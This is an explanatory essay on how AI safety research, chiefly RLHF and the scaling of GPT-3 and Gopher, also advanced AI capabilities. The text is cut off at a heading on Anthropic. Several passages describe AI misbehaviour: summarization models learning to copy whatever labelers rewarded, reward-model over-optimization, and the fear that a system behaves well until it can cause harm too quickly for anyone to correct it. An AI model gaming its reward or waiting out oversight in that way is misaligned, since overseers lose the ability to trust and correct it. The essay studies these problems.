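# Which AI safety research turned out to advance AI capabilities

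## How safety research can raise capability, and how to tell

AI safety research is work that people fund, or publicly justify, as a way to reduce harm from AI systems. Some of it has also made those systems better at their tasks or easier to sell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early case, a method for teaching simulated robots. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and the robots learned to behave in ways people would pick. Five years later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used the same method to make a language model follow written requests (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Paid workers still make these comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September lists "preference selection"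 among the workers' tasks.

So a technique with a safety rationale ended up in commercial products. It is harder to say whether that made powerful AI arrive sooner, or by how much, and the answer differs between techniques.

### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, developers feed it an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and it gives the model broad knowledge. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. When given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because pages that contain one question often contain several.

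The model then goes through further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Labs also reward models for answers that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests.

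During post-training, developers turn a model into a product and do much of the work of getting it to tell the truth and refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic says the post-training of its September 2026 models aimed to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. The same process produces the assistant and instills the values, which is a large part of why safety work and capability work keep overlapping.

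### Capability, elicitation and the alignment tax

Capability means what a system can do across tasks, regardless of who uses it or why. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives examples such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. It uses the term "capabilities externalities" for cases where a researcher tries to improve a safety measure and also raises general capability. A capability externality is a gain in capability, or in the speed of AI progress, that is a side effect of safety research.

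Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by better matching its confidence to its accuracy (calibration), or by not asserting what it has reason to think false (honesty). Getting more facts right is a capability improvement, and it may account for the whole of a higher truthfulness score, so they would rather researchers worked specifically on calibration and honesty.

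Post-training can also raise a model's score without giving it any new ability, by getting it to show abilities it already has, which is called elicitation. If a base model solves a certain kind of puzzle once in fifty tries, and every time after training, a user will think it transformed, even though it could already solve the puzzle. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training elicits capability when it reweights behavior the base model could already produce, and creates capability when it extends what the model can reach, so we can't assume that supervised fine-tuning elicits and reinforcement learning creates.

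The model's starting point also seems to matter a good deal. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested three small models on artificial tasks that require combining several skills. Models that could reliably do every step still sometimes failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never reached a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains. These are toy tasks, so the results are limited evidence. But whether a model already had an ability matters for assigning credit. If it did, other people could probably have found another way to bring it out, and whoever did it first may not have sped up progress by much.

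The alignment tax is the performance or money a developer loses by making a system safer. Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF their model did worse than the original GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though they recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining-style updates into the process. Sometimes the tax is close to zero. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted their models with 14 invented conversations to get them to act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The prompt typically made small models worse at coding and language tasks, while large models did about as well with it as without it.

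The tax can be negative, when the safer system also performs better. Jan Leike, a co-author of both the robot work and the GPT-3 work, makes this point in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* and counts two further taxes besides lost performance. One is the effort and expense of alignment, which Leike guesses came to between 5 and 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The other is delay, and the whole process took about nine months for GPT-3. Leike wants all three taxes as low as possible because customers can easily switch between language models. Even a 10% loss of performance might drive many of them to a competitor, which gives a company a strong incentive to drop the alignment technique.

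This is awkward for safety researchers. Companies adopt a technique most readily when its tax is low or negative, and a negative performance tax means the technique has raised performance.

### Four routes from safety work to capability

Safety research can raise capability most directly by improving a model's performance on tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that users prefer smarter models. Researchers who train a model to produce the summaries, answers and code that users prefer may therefore just be training it to be smarter, even if they call the work safety research.

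Safety research can also raise capability less visibly, by bringing in revenue. A model can become much more useful without doing much better on any standard test. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, the model that came out of the 2022 work, to base models of similar size, which are hard to steer. The company can spend what customers pay on chips and researchers for the next model. The results table of the original safety paper doesn't show this effect, so it is easy to overlook and very hard to measure.

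Safety work can also lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers. It said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In June it launched one, Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems screen the requests, and when they flag one that touches on cybersecurity or biology, for example, a weaker model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards did not make Fable 5 more capable, but Anthropic says they allowed it to put the model on general sale.

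An older worry is that safety work will make people feel safe when they aren't, and so lead them to deploy systems sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika didn't find this pressing in 2022, when many companies lacked any credible safety effort, but they advised the field to watch for it. Developers may also not need strong safeguards to release a model, and at least in the market for image generators, they didn't. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions, while its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and attracted more users. Leike, who gives this example, adds that the products differed in other ways too.

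Finally, other people use the knowledge that safety research produces and pursue what it draws attention to. Any lab can use a published method or benchmark. By the time Leike wrote about alignment taxes, DeepMind and Anthropic were training assistants through much the same steps as OpenAI. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend benchmarks because a good one turns a vague goal into a number and can get a large community working on it. They had safety goals in mind, but a test of whether a model can find flaws in software is equally useful to someone trying to build a model that does so. Competitors can also learn from a report of an alarming capability that it is possible to build.

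### Why a large gain can mean little acceleration

Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in January that raises a model's score on a coding test from 40 to 60. Suppose also that a product team at another company, which just wanted better coding tools, would have published the same method in February. Then the safety team brought the 20-point gain forward by one month.

Another team might find a fix worth only 2 points, in an area nobody else is studying, that would otherwise have taken three years to appear. Multiplying points by months gives this fix a score of 72, against 20 for the larger one. The calculation is crude because it leaves out whatever people built on each method in the meantime, and a month's head start at the right moment might bring in funding that lasts longer than the month. Still, the date a technique would have arrived anyway can matter more than the size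 of the gain. The counterfactual is what would have happened, and when, if the safety researchers had not done the work.

To judge a technique fairly, one has to ask five things:

1. Did people fund it or justify it as safety work?
2. What capability gain did anyone measure?
3. Who adopted it?
4. Would it have come anyway, and when?
5. What safety benefit did it bring?

Safety research can have mixed motives. Christiano and colleagues cited the concern that AI systems might pursue objectives at odds with human values. In the same introduction, they hoped to expand the impact of reinforcement learning by applying it to tasks whose goals are hard to write down, which is a respectable capability aim. This report still counts such work as safety research because the label depends on a paper's stated purpose, not its effect.

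Adoption is easier to trace, at least when companies publish how they train their models. The counterfactual, whether the advance would have happened without the safety research, is harder to establish because nobody can observe it. The best available evidence is usually indirect, such as other people already working on the same thing for other reasons, or a commercial need so strong that somebody would soon have met it.

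Safety benefit is hard to establish because safety scores can rise without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of a few dozen models a single capability score, based on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then checked how closely this score correlated with results on tests used to measure safety or alignment. For chat models, MT-Bench, which grades conversation by how well it matches human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. This comparison makes their case look a little stronger than it is, because a test tends to correlate better with an average of many tests than with one other test. Still, a correlation of 78.7% makes it hard to treat a higher MT-Bench score, on its own, as evidence of a safer model.

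Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone passes off a capability gain as safety progress. They propose counting work as safety research only if its goals are measurably separate from general capability, though it is disputed whether the two can be separated at all.

### Advancing safety faster than capability

In 2002, before any of these techniques existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the usual standard for investments of this kind, differential technological development. The idea is to try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reproduces his argument that nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in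 what order. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives low-emission technology as a familiar case where relative timing can limit a harm.

For AI, the idea is to advance safety faster than capability. To apply it, Hendrycks and Mazeika say researchers should measure how much their method improves a safety goal, separately measure its effect on general capability, and show that the balance between the two has improved. More cautious researchers can aim for no capability gain. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an AI safety textbook, gives students similar advice.

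Under this standard, a technique can do well despite a capability externality, for example if it brings capability forward by a month but an important protection forward by two years. A method that protects nobody has achieved nothing, even if it doesn't advance capability.

Researchers disagree about how much safety research depends on capable models. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic argued that researchers used to have an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because no general and highly capable AI existed to study. Large language models removed that excuse, and in their view the best way to prepare for more advanced systems was to align the current ones first. Hendrycks and Mazeika respond to a stronger claim, that safety researchers must themselves advance capabilities to study long-term problems. They think plenty of neglected safety work doesn't require this, and that the rest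 of the field will supply more capable models anyway. The two positions are compatible in principle, but they conflict at a lab that has to build a capable model before it can study it.

The standard is also hard to apply in advance. Nielsen points out that informed people often disagree about which technologies are defensive. A missile shield protects a country but might also tempt it to strike first. Bostrom himself recommended getting superintelligence early in his 2002 paper, arguing that it would help against other threats such as self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call superintelligence defensive. He advises continually re-evaluating whether a line of work still qualifies, getting independent judgments from varied sources, and studying past technologies whose effects surprised people.

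## Learning from human preferences

RLHF is probably the best-documented safety technique to have ended up in commercial products. Its developers wrote down why they wanted it, and between 2017 and 2022 researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published five sets of experiments with enough data to judge its effects. Other researchers had already spent years training machines on human ratings and rankings, but on simpler tasks, and Christiano and colleagues describe their contribution as scaling that approach up to modern neural networks.

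### How the method works

Training has three steps. First, a paid worker, called a labeler, compares two of the model's answers to the same request and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when making comparisons than when giving absolute scores, such as marks out of ten.

Second, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, a formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a prediction:

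P(labeler prefers A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here exp(a) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the labeler picks A. If the labeler picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's, say to 1.6 and 1.4, and the predicted chance of A falls to 55%. Only the gap between the scores matters, as with chess ratings, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

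Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, which makes the method practical. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) got good results on one task from 5,000 human comparisons and two million samples scored by the reward model.

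The reward model is only an approximation of the labelers, and a model that trains against it for long enough will exploit its mistakes. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_start)

In this formula, p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how heavily increases in probability are penalized. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made an answer with a score of 2 10,000 times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.1 × ln(10,000), or about 0.9, which reduces the reward to about 1.1. An answer that scores 1.5 and whose probability hasn't changed has no penalty, so it gets a higher reward.

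### Why safety researchers wanted it

Some goals are very hard to write down. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition may let the robot score well without doing what the programmer wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't always work either, because a person can't easily show how to move a body that has many joints and looks nothing like a human's. But people can often recognize a good attempt.

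Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, gives a further reason in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In his view, the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, rate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the system to take highly rated actions. He expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties, and possibly to fail altogether, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

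Christiano already had more elaborate remedies in mind, such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to handle parts of a problem too big for them. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to weren't interested in the deeper difficulties, because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for much more mundane reasons. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection. The remedies also need the same training methods. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and developers still have to train them on that judge's expensive verdicts. In this sense, RLHF was a first step toward scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided.

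Safety researchers then did most of the work of bringing the technique to market. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, but a team that Geoffrey Irving started completed it in 2019. Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and some members began applying it there.

Christiano wrote this account after ChatGPT came out, when he had a reputation to defend, but earlier papers support it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) says that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated its methods. The worry was that more powerful systems would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

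Some safety researchers object that RLHF covers up problems, because it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad, and some bad behavior looks fine. Christiano accepts the premise but replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the problems, and that developers would otherwise patch the same problems in cruder ways. He thinks a stronger objection would be that this whole approach to alignment is impractical, since most of the benefits he claims would then disappear, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that.

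### Robots, games and summaries

In the 2017 experiments, the system learned only from human judgments of paired video clips, each one or two seconds long, without access to the real score of the game or simulation. On eight simulated robotics tasks, it nearly matched a system trained on the real score after 700 comparisons. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. On Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human feedback. On Enduro, a racing game, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing other cars.

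The method was most valuable for tasks that had no score. The researchers used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do one backflip after another and land upright each time. Even an Atari run with 5,000 comparisons cost only an estimated $25 for computing and $36 for labor at the US minimum wage.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labelers read a book excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most cheerful one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. Labelers preferred text from the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's text 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices made little difference.

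Summarizing was harder. After 60,000 human judgments, the models had mostly learned to copy. On news articles, they copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 84% to 16%, but they liked a plain copy of the article's first three sentences even better. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check. The models had learned to produce what the labelers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted, which is a harmless example of the problem that worries safety researchers.

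Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this by supervising the labelers more closely. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the summaries of a model trained on these comparisons, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

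About a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters came from the trained models writing longer summaries. The experiment shows that preference training worked very well, but not that it was the best use of the money. The feedback took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the researchers couldn't afford to test what the same effort would have achieved if spent on writing high-quality examples for a model to imitate.

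Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effects of too much training. They trained models against the same reward model, with drift penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labelers rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually they gave worse ratings to summaries that the reward model scored higher. Researchers call this over-optimization. It limits how much capability a developer can get from a fixed set of comparisons, and it gave safety researchers a failure they could study in the laboratory, as Christiano had hoped.

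### Training assistants

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from single tasks to whatever customers typed, in their work on InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked four to nine of the model's outputs at a time. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model. They then compared models with 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3.

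Labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt and examples to make it follow instructions 71% of the time. They preferred it to a GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning 73.4% of the time. That last figure is the best estimate of what the preference stage added, although that stage also used a lot of extra human data. Labelers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a plain GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

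When the researchers mixed in some of the original pretraining, the scores on academic tests recovered unevenly. The score on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events, ended up above GPT-3's, while the reading and translation scores remained somewhat lower. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well, because it lowered the scores the reward model gave and never fully restored the reading scores.

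All this took very little computing compared with training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second sustained for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and the preference stage took 60, about 1.6% of GPT-3's total. Jan Leike's guess for the whole alignment effort is higher because it covers more than the final training runs. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, which is also a commercial argument for alignment work.

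The safety results were more modest. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, as one would expect from a model that follows instructions better. During training, the researchers had put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful, and they left refusing such requests for later work.

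Anthropic began studying refusals the same year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of comparisons. In the first, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the second, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, so that training could discourage such answers. The researchers then trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

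Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people found harmless, and the reverse was also true. At one stage, the assistants recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Larger reward models handled a mixture of the two kinds of comparisons better.

The training's effect on ordinary tests also depended on model size. Averaged over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language, the small models got worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better when they answered without seeing examples first, and did about as well as before when the prompt included examples. The small models may have got worse because nearly all the comparisons involved text from the largest model, which the small ones could not have written.

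### The case for a negative alignment tax

Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises capability, and for large models their answer was "an almost-categorical no". They thought developers therefore had little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. If alignment training makes models more capable, companies will make their models safer out of self-interest, without having to be persuaded or forced. This is a good argument, and its prediction that companies would adopt the training has proved correct.

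But whether the alignment tax is negative depends on the measure. Training InstructGPT on human preferences slightly lowered its scores on academic tests but made labelers like its outputs much more. Similar training improved Anthropic's large models on both measures, though Bai and colleagues call the improvements on the tests modest.

The alignment tax also differs between the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of the training. When workers judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained for helpfulness alone to those also trained to be harmless. Bai and colleagues think this is partly an artifact of how they collected the data. Workers had picked out the most harmful answers, so the model learned what to avoid but never saw a very good reply to a harmful request. They still expect some of the conflict to be real. The training as a whole therefore had a negative tax, but the part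 that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests probably had a positive one. A company that cared only about sales could train its models to be helpful and do little to make them harmless.

Bai and colleagues don't find the bonus surprising, because they call aligned behavior "just another capability". They also point out that the method works for any goal. In one of the GPT-2 experiments, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent text with as negative a tone as possible.

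### Does it add ability or bring it out?

For the simulated robots, RLHF clearly created an ability. The network started with random settings and could do nothing, and an hour later it could do backflips. A language model has already been pretrained when RLHF begins, so it is much harder to tell whether RLHF created an ability.

The cleanest evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared GPT-4's scores before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. The prompts included worked answers from a similar exam, which showed the base model how to respond. These examples made the comparison a fair test of knowledge and reasoning, but they also removed most of the advantage that RLHF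 has in ordinary use, where people type a question and expect an answer. Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence of how well a model handles long pieces of work.

Anthropic's coding results also show RLHF bringing out an ability the model already had. Bai and colleagues took models already trained on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversation, with almost no code in it. The largest model got better at writing short programs. It stayed ahead of the original even when both had 100 tries at each problem, which looks like new ability, because a model that had only become more reliable should lose its lead when the other gets many attempts. But the original did slightly better than the RLHF model when the researchers put a couple of code examples in its prompt.

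The mathematics of the drift penalty also supports the elicitation view, at least formally. Ziegler and colleagues show that at the ideal end point of training, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β). An answer that the starting model would never give therefore stays at zero, but a rare answer can gain enormously. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores one point more than all the others, its odds against them rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. If it used to appear once in 22,000 tries, it would now appear about half the time. This is still elicitation, strictly speaking, but no ordinary user would have got that answer out of the original model.

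Bai and colleagues suspected that the question might be ill-defined and suggested a way to sharpen it. Early in training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the model's drift from its starting point, as one would expect from small adjustments to existing behavior. They conjectured that as long as this relationship holds, training only refocuses the model. However, the relationship doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new.

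On balance, the evidence suggests that preference training in 2022 and 2023 mostly brought out abilities that language models already had. That makes it less likely that RLHF was the only way to reach them. But good prompting didn't produce the whole gain. When GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt, evaluators still preferred InstructGPT's outputs 71% of the time. The gain also mattered because almost nobody knew how to write such a prompt.

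### Preference training since 2025

Preference training has since become one part of a longer process that also includes supervised fine-tuning and rewards for answers that a computer can check. Comparisons remain useful for qualities that a computer can't easily check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable, and Anthropic still had workers making them for its September 2026 models. AI systems now make some of the comparisons too. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used AI judgments for harmlessness and human judgments for helpfulness.

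The more stages training has, the harder it is to tell which one caused a gain. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports experiments that varied the supervised examples a model saw before reinforcement learning. With more examples, the model Qwen3 scored substantially higher after the supervised stage, but its score after reinforcement learning stayed the same. The choice of examples mattered more. Training on the longest ones improved the final result, while several other selections made it significantly worse, even though all of them had raised the score after the supervised stage.

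So a model's score before reinforcement learning is a poor predictor of how well it will perform afterward. Qu's toy experiments suggest one reason: a model may first need practice at combining its skills. Both results make it risky to credit the last stage of training with every capability that appears after it, though neither is specifically about human preferences.

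## Building larger models for safety reasons

Preference training worked better on large language models than on small ones, and some of the people who built the large ones gave safety as a reason. Paul Christiano, who defends his own work on RLHF, thinks safety-minded people are more likely to have sped up AI by building larger models than through side effects of their research. In an online discussion, he estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about whether their work advanced capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought the field had kept favoring clever ideas over spending more on bigger networks, and that safety-minded people may have corrected this mistake sooner than others would have, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He added that they did this deliberately, expecting a big advance in capability.

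Some people who built larger models for safety reasons thought safety researchers needed models that could discuss human values. Others thought language models were a safer route to advanced AI than agents that learn from scratch by trial and error. Still others wanted safety-minded people to have influence at the companies building the most advanced systems.

### A board seat at OpenAI

The last of these reasons led to a grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder whose causes include risks from advanced AI, announced that it had recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art.

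Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence. Under the agreement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organizations that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped that a close relationship with a leading lab would make safety research more respectable and improve it as a career. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisors and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

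Critics objected to the grant at once. Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI was mostly getting an endorsement as a safety project, since the money meant little to it.

Open Philanthropy's money probably didn't advance capability by much, because OpenAI had other significant funders. In a later forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one participant recalls that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, seemed happy to have Open Philanthropy on board but didn't need it. Another says that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what any one board member changed. He didn't stop OpenAI from growing. A little over two years after its founding, OpenAI announced that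 it would spend more on staff and computing power, and listed Karnofsky among its board members. His agenda had consisted of alignment research, policy analysis and high-quality basic research, and had never included slowing down.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team and also pushed to make its language models bigger. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes Amodei's arguments for this, while arguing more broadly that safety researchers drove much of AI's progress. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI only in 2021, so his account of these years at OpenAI is second-hand. It draws partly on two books, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

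Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on GPT-1. Amodei then championed GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. In 2019 he told Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on training language models from human preferences, gave Mallaby a more practical reason. Irving's team had struggled to get the models to obey instructions, and eventually decided to make them stronger.

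Later results from Bai and colleagues partly support them. Small models got worse at ordinary tests after alignment training, so a safety researcher who had only small models would have learned much less about how to train an assistant.

As Ngo understands it, Amodei also had a motive besides safety, which was to increase OpenAI's lead over China. The safety researchers also disagreed with one another. Christiano had already criticized the idea that nobody could do meaningful safety work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, and Ngo thinks Amodei and Irving's reasoning was similar to that idea. In writing about GPT-2, Mallaby lists Christiano with Amodei and Irving as people who favored the aggressive scaling that became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race", but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo believes Christiano opposed the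 strategy inside OpenAI, but couldn't find any public criticism of the company from his time there.

### The scaling laws

Before GPT-3 came out, OpenAI researchers had worked out roughly what a larger model would gain. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured how well each predicted text. Their measure is called the loss. If a model gives the actual next token (a word or part of a word) a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), and the researchers averaged this over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better predictions. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, they found:

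L(N) = (88 trillion / N)^0.076

For a model the size of GPT-2, N is 1.5 billion. Dividing gives about 58,700, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. For a model the size of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger, the same steps give 1.60. A loss of 2.30 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 1.60 means about 20%.

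These figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes more data than GPT-3 had for its size, and applying it to GPT-3 meant extrapolating far beyond the largest model in the study, which had 1.5 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as descriptions of particular experimental conditions, because the exponent can change when the conditions do.

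Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide computing power between model size and training data. With ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only about 1.9 times as much data, which would lower the loss by about 11%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

Ten times the computing power gave only an 11% improvement, but Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was about to stop. The shape of the network also hardly mattered, so a company could improve its models by spending more on computing power, without waiting for a new idea. It could also estimate the result before spending the money. This made the paper valuable to anyone who wanted to build a more capable model. Its abstract and introduction don't mention safety, so by its stated purpose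 it was capability research, even though some of its authors cared a great deal about safety.

Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that human-level AI was plausible. He originally cited it as an example of how Amodei, who co-wrote it, was unwilling to hold back work that would speed up AI. He retracted that claim after readers commented that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months, and one said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

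### DeepMind turns to language models

Irving took the case for language models to DeepMind. According to Ngo, who was there, its leaders paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. The few people who thought seriously about human-level AI mostly expected it to come from agents learning in virtual worlds. Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, doubted that a system could get far on language alone, without experience of the things words refer to. Irving replied that human writers have that experience and that their knowledge is in the text. He also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but couldn't say so. Mallaby credits Irving's arrival with swaying DeepMind toward language models.

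In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) reports that Gopher had 280 billion parameters and beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks with comparable results. Its gains were largest on reading comprehension and fact-checking, and smaller on logic and mathematics.

The safety rationale for Gopher is easier to document than the one for GPT-3 because it is in the paper. Rae and colleagues call the development of safe AI "a central motivation of our work". They cite debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, related schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. These schemes need models that can follow human discussion and reasoning, which the researchers saw as a reason to build highly capable ones. They also found that larger models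 wrote more toxic text when given toxic prompts, but were better at recognizing it. When they prompted the models to act as a polite assistant, toxicity no longer rose with size.

Irving's move probably led DeepMind to build Gopher sooner, but perhaps not much sooner. OpenAI published GPT-3 in the same year that work on Gopher began, and DeepMind could hardly have ignored it.

Some people at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer path to advanced AI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Sam Marks, who leads a scalable oversight team at Anthropic, still finds this convincing. In a comment on Ngo's essay, he points out that today's models produce text that roughly narrates their thoughts, and that people can monitor this text. Ngo objects that language models turned out to be a crucial missing piece for AI in general, so anyone who sped them up directly advanced capabilities.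 He also doubts that the argument was sincere, because researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built large language models and then applied reinforcement learning to them.

That last objection seems too strong. RLHF starts from a model that has already learned from human text, and the drift penalty keeps the model fairly close to that starting point. A person could therefore reasonably fear agents trained from scratch and still accept RLHF. But this argument is less reassuring as companies do more reinforcement learning, because their models depend less on imitating people.

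### Anthropic and the frontier

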